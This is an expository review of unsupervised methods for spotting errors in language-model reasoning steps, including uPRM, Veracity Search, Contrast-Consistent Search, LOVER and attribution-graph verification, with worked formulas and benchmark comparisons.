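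Choosing the most probable candidate doesn't require labelled data, because there is no threshold to set. However, the checker flags errors more readily as solutions get longer. If every step has p⁺ = 0.8, "no error" has a probability of 0.33 in a five-step solution, which is higher than the 0.20 for an error at step 1. In a nine-step solution, "no error" falls to 0.13 and the checker flags step 1, even though "correct" is more probable than "incorrect" at every step. Error-free solutions in ProcessBench average 5.1 steps for GSM8K and 8.7 for OlympiadBench, so this could cause false alarms on the harder problems.

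### Scoring several solutions together

As a baseline, Gadetsky and colleagues use this score on each solution separately. For uPRM, they put about 13 solutions one after another in the same conversation, each with its candidate marks, and average the solutions' scores. The probabilities the model gives to the fifth solution's marks therefore depend on the first four solutions and their marks.

Earlier marks are meant to act as worked examples. If they follow a rule the model knows, such as "wrong steps get a minus", the later marks become easier to predict and the joint score rises. *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues, 2025) had already applied this idea to ordinary questions, looking for the set of answers with the highest joint probability. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B towards such answers raised accuracy by an average of 23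 percentage points over 13 language tasks, and on six of them it matched fine-tuning on correct answers.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a related procedure. The model first labels all the examples itself. The algorithm then repeatedly trains the model on most of the labelled examples and relabels the rest, so that each label becomes predictable from the others. It also fixes labels that contradict one another. uPRM has no such step, although one would clearly apply to reasoning, since two solutions to the same problem with different final answers can't both be free of errors.

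A joint score measures consistency, and marks can be consistent but wrong. In early experiments, Gadetsky and colleagues found that the score was very high when every solution was marked as having its first error at step 1, and also when no solution was marked as having an error. After a dozen solutions marked only with pluses, the model is likely to predict another plus whatever the next step contains. Sun and colleagues saw a different failure in FreePRM, which could put all its probability on the "buffer" at every step and so not judge any step correct or incorrect.

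For example, suppose there are 13 solutions of six steps each (the numbers here are invented). If a false marking gives all 78 steps a plus, and the model gives each plus a probability of 0.99, the joint score is −0.06 per solution. The true marking stops at the first error in a solution, so it has only 60 marks. If the model gives each of those a probability of 0.95, the true marking scores −0.24 per solution, lower than the false one.

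The correction is a penalty that applies when too many solutions have one of these two extreme verdicts. A solution with T steps has the weight

W = 1 + log √(T + 1)

so longer solutions count for a little more. If the extreme verdicts account for over 75% of the total weight in the batch, the joint score falls by the excess, divided by the number of solutions. In the example, W is 1.97, and the all-plus marking loses 0.49 per solution. Its score falls to −0.55, below the true marking's −0.24. But if the model had given the true marks only 0.8 each, their score would have been −1.03, and the all-plus marking would still have won. Gadetsky and colleagues themselves call the correction a weak safeguard. They report that changing the 75% limit made no significant difference.

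The penalty also assumes that in a typical batch at least a quarter of the solutions first go wrong after step 1. This is reasonable for a mixture of good and bad solutions to hard problems. It is false for a strong model on easy problems, where the penalty favours marking errors that aren't there. The effect is limited because moving a six-step solution out of the extremes reduces the penalty by at most 1.97. Ignoring the effect on later solutions, a false marking can therefore be chosen over the true one only if it is at least 14% as probable (e to the power −1.97).

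### Training a separate scorer

Trying every combination of marks for a whole batch would be far too slow. Thirteen six-step solutions, with seven candidates each, have almost 100 billion combinations. Gadetsky and colleagues instead train a scorer to propose good marks. The scorer is a copy of the same Qwen model with a small set of added weights. They put a special token after each step, take the hidden state there, and pass it through a two-layer network that outputs the probability that the step is correct. The product rule from the worked example then turns these probabilities into a probability for each possible position of the first error.

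In training, the scorer assigns these probabilities to each solution in a batch, and the program draws one position per solution at random. It inserts the corresponding marks, has the original model compute the joint score, and adjusts the scorer to make positions that scored higher than expected more likely. This is reinforcement learning with the joint score as the reward. A second network estimates how the marks on one solution will affect the scores of later ones, which makes the adjustments less noisy. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 graphics processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a scorer trained on human labels for the same solutions.

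The finished scorer reads one solution at a time, so the long conversation is needed only in training.

The training objective adds γ times the entropy of the scorer's distribution over positions, to keep the scorer from settling on one position too early. With γ = 1, the entropy dropped almost to zero within 400 of the 1,000 updates. With γ = 9, the distribution stayed close to uniform, so the scorer learned little. The researchers chose γ = 3, which made the entropy fall gradually.

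The effect of γ is easy to calculate for a single solution. If P(j) is the probability of a first error at j according to the original model, the distribution that maximises the expected score plus γ times the entropy is

p(j) ∝ P(j)^(1/γ)

For γ = 1, this is P itself. For γ = 3, the probabilities in the worked example change from 0.10, 0.54, 0.108 and 0.252 to about 0.19, 0.34, 0.20 and 0.26. They are closer together but in the same order, with step 2 still the highest. A scorer trained to the optimum on single solutions would therefore flag the same steps as the original model for any γ. The near-zero entropy at γ = 1 probably comes from joint scoring, in which each confident mark makes similar marks on the other solutions more probable.

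### Results on ProcessBench

Gadetsky and colleagues compared uPRM with the original model's verdicts on single solutions. The table also includes a result from Zheng and colleagues, who had the same Qwen model write eight critiques of each solution and took the majority verdict. The figures are F1 scores, given as percentages.

| Use of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
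|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdicts, one solution at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |
| Written critiques, majority of eight | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 |

uPRM improves on the immediate verdicts by 8.5 to 13.3 points, with the largest gains on the olympiad-level sets. It finds more errors and also raises fewer false alarms. On OlympiadBench, it names the first error in 35% of flawed solutions, up from 22%, and passes 55% of flawless ones, up from 46%. On GSM8K, the share of flawless solutions that it passes rises from 75% to 89%.

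These are real gains over a weak baseline, but uPRM is still unreliable on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, it finds the first error in 34% of the 759 flawed solutions (about 258) and wrongly reports an error in 52% of the 241 flawless ones (about 125). Its average F1 of 48.4% is below that of the best reward models trained on human labels.

Written critiques need no training and do better than uPRM on all four sets, though by only 0.7 to 2.3 points outside GSM8K. They take far more compute at inference, because the model has to write eight analyses of every solution, while uPRM needs a single pass. These results may mean that uPRM gets most of the benefit of written checking without writing out an analysis. The 11-point gap on GSM8K is probably due to arithmetic, which is much easier to check in writing.

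Gadetsky and colleagues attribute the improvement over single-solution verdicts to joint scoring. But uPRM differs from the baseline in both joint scoring and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint scoring. Training a scorer on single-solution scores would have separated the two, but they don't report such a run. The formula for p(j) gives their explanation some support, since perfect training on single-solution scores wouldn't change any decisions. In practice, though, a scorer with limited capacity can't copy every quirk of the original verdicts, and it may average out some of their noise across thousands of solutions, which could account for part of the gain.

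### Whether uPRM is unsupervised

uPRM's training uses neither step labels nor correct answers, so it is label-free in a sense that Math-Shepherd and FreePRM are not. Labels could still have influenced it indirectly.

The original model is instruction-tuned, and its verdicts are the only source of information about correctness. Gadetsky and colleagues point out that this tuning did not involve step-level correctness labels, but it may have involved outcome labels. If Qwen's developers trained the model on mathematics problems with known answers, as is common, the verdicts depend partly on those answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) says of related methods that the optimisation is unsupervised but the whole pipeline, including the training of the original model, is semi-supervised. The same description fits uPRM. A user can apply it to a new set of solutions without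 labelling them, but a model without that earlier training might give much worse verdicts.

The training solutions come from PRM800K, with the human labels removed. As with GeoReason, if the solutions stop at the first error, the place where a text ends could still reveal the label. Zheng and colleagues note that solutions in one of PRM800K's two test sets stop there. Gadetsky and colleagues don't say whether they used complete or shortened solutions. Any leak would probably be small, since the scorer processes text from left to right and has no information about whether another step follows. Shortened solutions would still differ from those of an ordinary user, which continue after the first error.

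The researchers chose γ without labels, by looking at how entropy changed during training. This requires judgment, because γ can't be chosen by simply maximizing the joint score, which was highest at γ = 1, where the scorer had collapsed.

The researchers did use labels during development. They reported that the joint score was usually higher for marks "close to ground truth", so they must have compared it with the true marks. They also found the all-plus and first-step collapses in these early experiments and designed the penalty in response. A user could notice both collapses without labels, so the method's dependence on labels seems minor, and much weaker than if they had searched for the best layer or weights on a labelled test.

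More seriously, the method cannot correct a mistake that the original model makes consistently. If the model marks the false formula cos θ = cos(180° − θ) as correct wherever it appears, those marks agree with one another, so joint scoring gives them a higher score. Even so, Gadetsky and colleagues found uPRM about as useful as supervised models for choosing among answers and as a reward in reinforcement learning.

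### Latent Veracity Inference

A checker that knows the correct final answer has a further source of evidence, since the right verdicts on the steps should help to explain that answer. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, treat the correctness of each step as a hidden variable that is either true or false. For a question x and a chain z with N steps, an assignment v is a list of N such values. Its score is

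R(v) = P(v | x, z) × P(y* | x, z, v)

where y* is the correct answer. The factor P(v | x, z) is the model's own verdict on the steps, much like uPRM's score for a single solution. The factor P(y* | x, z, v) is the probability of the correct answer after the model has read the steps and their verdicts.

Many of the tests use ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. Suppose a problem states that Polly is a jompus and that jompuses are overcast, and asks whether Polly is overcast. The chain repeats the two premises correctly and then says "Polly is not overcast". To use made-up numbers, the model might give a probability of 0.5 to the assignment that marks all three steps true, but only 0.1 to the correct answer given that assignment, so R is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. It might give 0.2 to the assignment that marks only the last step false, and 0.9 to the correct answer given that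 assignment, so R is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The second assignment, which has the better verdicts, gets the higher R, although the model gave it a lower probability before taking the answer into account.

One could also show the model the correct answer first and then ask for the verdicts. If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the two orders would give the same result by Bayes' rule, but language models' probabilities aren't. Kim and colleagues use the answer-first order as a baseline.

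An 11-step chain has 2,048 possible assignments, so they look for a good one with an algorithm called Veracity Search:

1. Build a starting assignment by going through the steps in order and giving each one the value, true or false, that makes the correct answer and the values so far more probable.
2. Pick a step at random and reverse its value, which gives a new assignment v′.
3. Accept v′ with probability min(1, (R(v′)/R(v))^β), and otherwise keep v.
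4. Repeat this 200 times while β rises from 0.5 to 1.

The search always accepts a change that raises R. It also accepts a change that halves R about 71% of the time at the start and 50% at the end, which helps it leave assignments that no single change can improve. Short chains don't need the search, because seven steps have only 128 possible assignments and the program could score them all. Kim and colleagues scored every assignment for 100 problems from each of two datasets. Assignments with a higher R tended to have more correct verdicts, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.79 depending on the model and dataset.

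### Results of Veracity Search

For the main tests, Kim and colleagues took correct chains and introduced errors into about half the steps. They measured the share of steps judged correctly. Guessing would score about 0.5. Each cell in the table shows the result for Veracity Search, followed in brackets by the best result from four baselines that showed the model the correct answer before asking it for verdicts.

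| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA (logic) | 0.910 (0.691) | 0.945 (0.692) | 0.948 (0.538) | 0.964 (0.536) |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.711 (0.623) | 0.751 (0.695) | 0.614 (0.568) | 0.646 (0.568) |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.935 (0.695) | 0.931 (0.590) | 0.836 (0.507) | 0.903 (0.535) |

Veracity Search does best on all three datasets, but its accuracy is much lower on GSM8K, the mathematics dataset, than on ProntoQA and CommonsenseQA. The way the artificial errors were made explains some of this difference. In ProntoQA and CommonsenseQA, a program negated random statements, and the results are often easy to spot. One corrupted step reads "not Brimpuses are grimpuses", and another is a sensible sentence with "False:" in front of it. In GSM8K, the program changed numbers by one, doubled them or halved them, which leaves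 no such clue.

The GSM8K errors are also unlike real ones. In the corrupted solution to the problem about Janet's ducks, the number of eggs laid changes from 16 to 17, and the number left after breakfast changes from 13 to 12. A later step still has the right number of eggs to sell, 9, and the final steps have the right earnings, $18. In a real solution, the wrong counts would carry through to the answer, but here the correct verdicts alternate between true and false with little connection between the steps.

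The baselines may also be weaker than they should be. All the methods, including Veracity Search, had five worked examples with verdicts in the prompt. In the sample prompts printed in the appendix, several verdicts are wrong. One marks "Polly is a jompus" as false, although the problem states it, and another marks the correct number of Janet's eggs as false. These errors may have been introduced in preparing the appendix, but if the real prompts also had them, they could explain why the baselines did hardly better than guessing, even on steps that begin with "False:".

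Kim and colleagues also tested chains that Qwen3-4B had written itself, with natural errors. Veracity Search got 92% of the verdicts right on ProntoQA and 86% on CommonsenseQA, against 74% and 59% for a baseline that prompts for all the verdicts at once. It got every verdict right in 50% of the ProntoQA chains and 59% of the CommonsenseQA chains. The baseline did so in essentially none, which again suggests a faulty prompt, because marking every step true should have succeeded on any flawless chain. These results are more relevant to real use, but the test didn't include mathematics, and GPT-4.1 supplied the "true" verdicts, so the results measure agreement with a stronger model.

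Knowing the correct answer doesn't always help the search mark steps correctly. In one ProntoQA example, the correct answer is that Max is not wooden, but the search marked both "Numpuses are wooden" and "Max is wooden" as true. And if a faulty step has no effect on the answer, P(y* | x, z, v) is about the same whether the step is marked true or false. The mark then depends on the model's own verdict, as it does in uPRM. This would matter most on hard mathematics, where flawed solutions often reach the correct answer.

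### A verifier that doesn't need the answer

Veracity Search needs the correct answer, so it is of little use on new problems. Kim and colleagues therefore ran it on 5,000 ProntoQA chains and fine-tuned Qwen models to predict the resulting verdicts from the question and the chain alone. They call the fine-tuned verifier Amortized Veracity Inference (AVI) because it relies on searches done once, for training, instead of a new search for each chain. A training pass over the data took 16 to 24 minutes on one graphics processor.

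On new ProntoQA chains with artificial errors, the 8-billion-parameter verifier got about 96% of verdicts right, compared with 66 to 67% for the prompted model. It did equally well on chains shorter or longer than those in its training data. However, the same program generated the training and test errors, so the verifier could have learned to recognise clumsy negations as well as false statements.

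AVI had a much smaller effect on natural errors than on artificial ones. Kim and colleagues show in their conference slides that negating the statements AVI marked false in artificially corrupted chains of five deductions raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52% to 81%. For chains that Qwen3-4B had written itself, the same kind of correction raised accuracy only from 71.2% to 73.0%. Some of this difference is unavoidable because most of Qwen3-4B's chains already led to the right answer before correction. On CommonsenseQA, where a model rewrote the doubtful steps instead of negating them, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.6%.

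AVI needs no labels when it checks a new chain, but the search that produces its training data uses the correct answer to every problem, which is an outcome label. The prompts also contain five examples with step labels. *Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels* also treats the quality of each step as a hidden variable and learns it from final outcomes. Like Math-Shepherd, AVI needs correct final answers, but it uses the model's probabilities for verdicts and answers instead of thousands of sampled continuations. A user without an answer key could try replacing y* with the most common answer among several sampled solutions. That would remove the need for outcome labels, but whenever the most common answer was wrong, the search would look for verdicts that made that wrong answer more probable.

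## Training a probe by logical consistency instead of labels

A model's verdicts depend on what it would write, but its hidden states can contain information that its output doesn't show. A probe can detect this information, as the Sudoku probe did, but training one normally requires labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaces the labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

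### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) starts from yes-no questions such as "Is 22+59=237?". It writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and takes the model's hidden state at the last token of each version. The most obvious difference between the two states is the final word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. The remaining difference should mostly reflect which version is true.

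A linear probe then turns each state into a probability that the text is true. If it gives p⁺ to the "Yes" version and p⁻ to the "No" version, the loss for that question is

L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term (consistency) is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term (confidence) is small only when one of the two is low. The second term alone wouldn't work either, because a probe could minimize it by outputting 0 for everything.

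| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, story completion and common-sense questions. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models, compared with 67.2% for prompting the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The loss may not matter much, since taking the direction in which the paired states differ most (their first principal component) gave 70.1%.

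### Which end of the scale means true

The first and last rows of the table have the same loss but give opposite answers. Replacing p with 1 − p everywhere leaves the loss of a consistent pair unchanged, so training can just as easily produce a probe that gives high scores to false statements.

Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the direction, computing the accuracy both ways and reporting the higher figure. They also describe a way to choose it without labels, at least in principle, using conjunctions. "A and B" is false if only one of A and B is true, so when two statements score at opposite ends of the scale, the probe should place their conjunction at the false end. A user could also check a few answers by hand. If the probe separates true from false 70% of the time, a majority of five checked answers will give the right direction about 84% of the time.

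### Other features that satisfy the same rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features other than truth satisfy the constraints. Any yes-no property of a question will do, such as whether it has more than ten words. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions longer than ten words, and the reverse for the rest, has zero loss, but it answers "Yes" to every long question and "No" to every short one. They also prove, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that for any trained probe and any set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

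These proofs don't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, they asked the model whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to about chance, and many of its runs sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, supposedly an expert on reviews, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the hidden states must have contained the right answer.

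The Alice result doesn't prove that the model represents her beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word in the answer matches the word in her opinion. Either explanation is a problem for a checker, because chains of thought contain many remarks such as "this is clearly right" that a probe could pick up in the same way.

### Replies and later tests

It is odd that "Banana" matters, since it appears in both versions of a question and should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain this by supposing that models also represent combinations of features, such as "either positive or banana, but not both". That combined feature differs between the two versions, and subtracting one overall average doesn't remove it.

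Laurito and colleagues address this by averaging the two states of each pair, which keeps what the versions share, and clustering these averages. They then subtract the means within each cluster. On Mistral-7B with random words added, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. They couldn't reproduce an earlier finding that probes picked up an opinion Alice had only implied. They acknowledge that their method doesn't separate what a model knows from what a character it simulates would believe.

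Cluster normalisation helped much less in a mathematics test by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), reported in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and used several methods, including CCS, to judge which was better. Adding a sentence in which a professor gives one of the two answers, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably reduce the professor's effect. A likely reason is that two random words split the data into two neat clusters, whereas the professor gives a different number each time.

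Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose the layer (by the accuracy of CCS on unmodified GSM8K) and the direction of the scale (by AUROC). Label-free methods other than probes can also fail because the target concept doesn't stand out in the model. For example, the labelling algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* did no better than guessing when the "better" poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun.

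### LOVER's three rules

CCS needs questions with two possible answers. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) adapted it to rankings, and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, adapt it to reasoning problems in general. Their verifier, LOVER, has the model write several solutions to each problem. It adds "This is a true answer." to one copy of each solution and "This is a false answer." to another, and passes the hidden state at the last token to a small neural network, which outputs p⁺ and p⁻. It then groups the solutions by final answer and trains the network on three rules:

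- **Negation:** a solution can't be both true and false. The loss is the same as in CCS.
- **Within a group:** solutions with the same final answer should have the same p⁺ and the same p⁻. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between them.
- **Between groups:** exactly one final answer is right. The program picks one solution at random from each group, and the loss is (Σ p⁺ − 1)² + H.

H is the entropy of the p⁺ values, rescaled to sum to 1. It keeps the network from giving every answer the same probability. The full objective is the sum of the three losses.

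Suppose the solutions to a problem have three different answers, with p⁺ values of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. These sum to 1, so the between-group loss is just the entropy, 0.39. If each answer has a p⁺ of 1/3, the loss rises to 1.10. If each has a p⁺ of 0.9, the sum is 2.7 and the loss is (2.7 − 1)² + 1.10, or 3.99.

Unlike CCS, this rule also fixes the direction of the scale. Reversing the first set of values gives 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95, and the loss rises from 0.39 to 1.86 because two of the answers now count as true. With only two answers, reversing the values doesn't change the loss. If all the solutions agree, the rule pushes the p⁺ of their shared answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

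The rule assumes that at least one solution is right. Wang and colleagues checked this for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, where ten solutions included a correct one 91.43% of the time. The assumption fails more often on harder problems, and when it fails, LOVER learns to label a wrong answer as true.

Farquhar and colleagues had expected their objection to still apply after rules of this kind were added, because a simulated person's beliefs are logically consistent too. They seem to be right about LOVER. Its loss is the same whether the probe gives 0.9 to the right answer or to a wrong one, with 0.05 for each of the other two. A probe could also satisfy all three rules by tracking which answer a professor mentioned, since that picks out one answer per problem. Wang and colleagues don't test LOVER with this kind of distraction.

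### LOVER's results

LOVER chooses an answer by scoring each solution as (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)/2 and either adding up the scores in each group or taking the highest one. Wang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, iGSM (synthetic arithmetic problems), the yes-no questions in HotpotQA, and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with up to ten options). CoT-Decoding, one of the baselines, scores a solution by how far the probability of its answer tokens exceeds that of the runners-up. The supervised verifier is LOVER's network trained on outcome labels. The figures below are the percentage of problems answered correctly, averaged over Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

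| Method | GSM8K | iGSM | HotpotQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.7 | 41.5 | 80.4 | 49.6 |
| CoT-Decoding, summed | 69.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 | 51.6 |
| LOVER, highest score | 68.2 | 38.7 | 78.9 | 50.8 |
| LOVER, summed | 74.8 | 45.3 | 81.5 | 52.9 |
| Supervised verifier | 78.8 | 47.5 | 83.2 | 53.0 |

LOVER with summed scores is the best label-free method in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. It averages 63.6%, against 60.3% for a majority vote and 65.6% for the supervised verifier, so it closes about three fifths of the gap between voting and the supervised verifier. Wang and colleagues emphasise that LOVER reaches about 95% of the supervised verifier's accuracy, but this is less informative because a majority vote already reaches about 91%. They don't compare LOVER with a process reward model.

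The summed version combines votes with scores, so it is a poor test of the scores themselves. Taking the single highest score removes the votes, and LOVER then averages 59.1%, slightly below voting. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the layer used. With Mistral on GSM8K, the highest-score version gets 50.4% using layer 20 but only 32 to 39% using any of the four other layers tested, while the summed version stays between 51.8% and 53.1%. These comparisons use test data, so if Wang and colleagues chose layer 20 because of them, the "highest score" results depend on labels.

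Two other results are puzzling. Wang and colleagues report that without the between-group rule, the network tends to call every solution true. If it gave every solution the same score, summing the scores would be the same as voting, which gets 43.8% with Mistral on GSM8K. LOVER without the rule gets 50.0%, so the network must still score some solutions differently. The second puzzle is that if 91.43% of GSM8K problems have a right answer among ten solutions, no method that chooses from those ten can score higher, yet LOVER scores exactly 91.43% with Qwen2.5-7B and the supervised verifier scores 92.11%. The limit may refer to another size of Qwen2.5 or another set of problems, since Wang and colleagues don't specify either.

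### From whole solutions to single steps

LOVER judges whole solutions rather than individual steps. Its within-group rule makes faulty steps harder to find, because it gives a flawed solution with the right answer the same score as a sound one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Dropping the rule lowered Mistral's summed accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.4 points.

Applying either method to steps would first require defining "true" for a step that depends on others. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, and multiplies these probabilities along the solution. The negation rule works with this definition. A contrast pair would consist of the problem and the solution up to and including the step, followed by "This step is correct" or "This step is incorrect". After the first error, the condition no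 longer holds and the probability is undefined. The training data should therefore stop at the first error, but without labels nobody knows where that is.

Other definitions avoid this gap but change the task. Under the labelling instructions in *ReProbe* (2025), a step is wrong if it contradicts an earlier one. If a solution claims that 17 × 24 = 418 and later uses the correct product, 408, the later step would be labelled wrong.

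LOVER's between-group rule doesn't apply to reasoning steps, because several next steps can all be correct. A weaker rule would be that two solutions with different final answers can't both be free of errors, so if the step probabilities are multiplied within each solution, the two products should add up to at most 1. If two eight-step solutions have a probability of 0.95 at every step, each product is 0.66 and the sum is 1.33, which breaks the rule. But the rule doesn't identify which of the sixteen steps is wrong, and a probe could satisfy it by giving every step a probability near 0.

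Steps are also less balanced than the data CCS was designed for. Burns and colleagues used equal numbers of each answer, whereas most steps in a typical solution are correct. Subtracting the averages is meant to remove the effect of wording, but if nearly every "correct" version in the training set is true, it also removes much of the difference between true and false. With nine in ten steps correct, the variance due to truth is only 36% of what it would be in a balanced set (4 × 0.9 × 0.1), so another feature is more likely to stand out. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS did significantly worse on GSM8K when all its training solutions were correct. To their surprise, it did as well as usual or better when all of them were wrong, which this argument doesn't explain.

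There seems to be no published test of CCS or LOVER on labelled reasoning steps. The closest is *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether a probe's output for a statement depends on the statements before it. In one of its school science questions, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and the probe has to classify whether New York's shortest days are in June. The paper uses a variant of CCS that requires the two states of a pair to be mirror images.

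With Llama 2 7B, this probe was right 63% of the time when trained on statements without premises and 87% when trained with the premises included. Comparing the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" was right 80% of the time, and a probe trained with labels and premises was right 96% of the time. A step-level version of CCS should therefore train on steps in context.

The probe trained with premises mostly treated them as true. It assigned an average probability of 0.86 to statements that followed from the premises, which fell to 0.54 when the text called the premises incorrect. This is useful for finding a first error, since a verifier should judge each step as if the earlier ones were true. But irrelevant premises, which the dataset includes as distractors, also changed the probe's output, typically by about two thirds as much as relevant ones did. In a long solution,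 most earlier steps aren't directly relevant to the current one, so a step's score could change considerably for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct.

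## How much accuracy is lost against trained probes

Someone who could label some steps needs to know how much better a trained detector would perform than a label-free one. A fair comparison requires both detectors to use the same language model, steps, definition of an error and metric. Subtracting scores from different studies can therefore mislead. In Alvarez and Baheri's tests, for example, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.678 on ProcessBench, while a label-free score in another study reached 0.765 on synthetic arithmetic. Because the problems were different, this gap doesn't show that labels do harm. Two of the studies below also use the name "MaxProb" for different scores. In one, it means the highest next-token probability at the end of a step, and in the other, the probability of the whole step.

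The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is a second way to measure ranking. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the detector flags. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. The PR-AUC of random guessing equals the share of steps that are wrong, so this baseline changes from one dataset to the next. A PR-AUC of 0.2 is well above guessing if 6% of the steps are wrong, but below it if half of them are.

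### Attribution graphs

An ordinary probe takes a hidden state as it is. Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) instead describes the computation behind it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, introduced CRV and compared it with label-free scores and ordinary probes on the same steps. The method has four stages:

1. Replace each MLP block of Llama 3.1 8B (the part of a layer that processes every token separately) with a transcoder. This is a network that imitates the block using 131,072 features, of which only 128 can be active at a time. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.
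2. At the last token of a step, trace backwards from the most probable next tokens to the features and input tokens that contributed most to them. The result is an attribution graph, in which the connections show how strongly one element influenced another.
3. Keep the parts that account for about 80% of the influence, and summarise them in numbers such as the count of active features, their highest activation, their spread over the layers and the density of the connections.
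4. Train a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

The transcoders learn from unlabelled text, so CRV uses labels only in the fourth stage. The summary numbers it takes as input include two label-free scores, the highest next-token probability and the entropy.

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K problems, all solved by Llama 3.1 8B. A larger Llama model judged each step with the correct answer in its prompt. For the two synthetic sets, a program also checked each step, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the program and the larger model agreed. They discarded all steps after the first error in each solution. Of the remaining steps, 0.2% were wrong for Boolean expressions, 1.2% for arithmetic and 6.6% for GSM8K.

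### The same steps with and without labels

The figures are AUROCs over steps.

| Detector | Trained on step labels | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability (MaxProb) | No | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.574 | 0.602 | 0.555 |
| Entropy | No | 0.536 | 0.600 | 0.567 |
| Temperature scaling | No | 0.588 | 0.597 | 0.544 |
| Energy | No | 0.511 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
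| Chain-of-Embedding, CoE-R | No | 0.532 | 0.585 | 0.524 |
| Chain-of-Embedding, CoE-C | No | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.536 |
| CoT-Kinetics | No | 0.536 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Small neural-network probe | Yes | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| CRV | Yes | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

Energy is the best label-free score on two of the three datasets. It is −log Σ exp(zᵥ), where zᵥ is the logit of token v, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, so energy contains information that surprisal and entropy don't. CoT-Kinetics, like Chain-of-Embedding, measures how hidden states change from layer to layer.

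The best label-free score beats both ordinary probes on every dataset, but these probes seem unusually weak, so checking without labels may still lose accuracy compared with better probes. Zhao and colleagues chose the layer for each probe on a small labelled validation set, and for Boolean expressions and GSM8K the best was layer 0, which contains the token embeddings before any processing. The average of these embeddings over a step depends only on which tokens the step contains, not their order, so "5 + 3 = 8" and "8 + 5 = 3" have the same average, although only the first is true.

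The linear probe may be weak here because it has to fit 4,096 weights and the Boolean set has only about 250 wrong steps. In Alvarez and Baheri's comparison, a linear probe did beat entropy.

CRV does much better than the probes. All three detectors train on step labels, so the improvement must come from CRV's features and classifier. CRV beats the best label-free score by 0.171 on Boolean expressions, 0.160 on arithmetic and 0.076 on GSM8K. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best label-free score's margin over that is 34%, 62% and 62% of CRV's, respectively.

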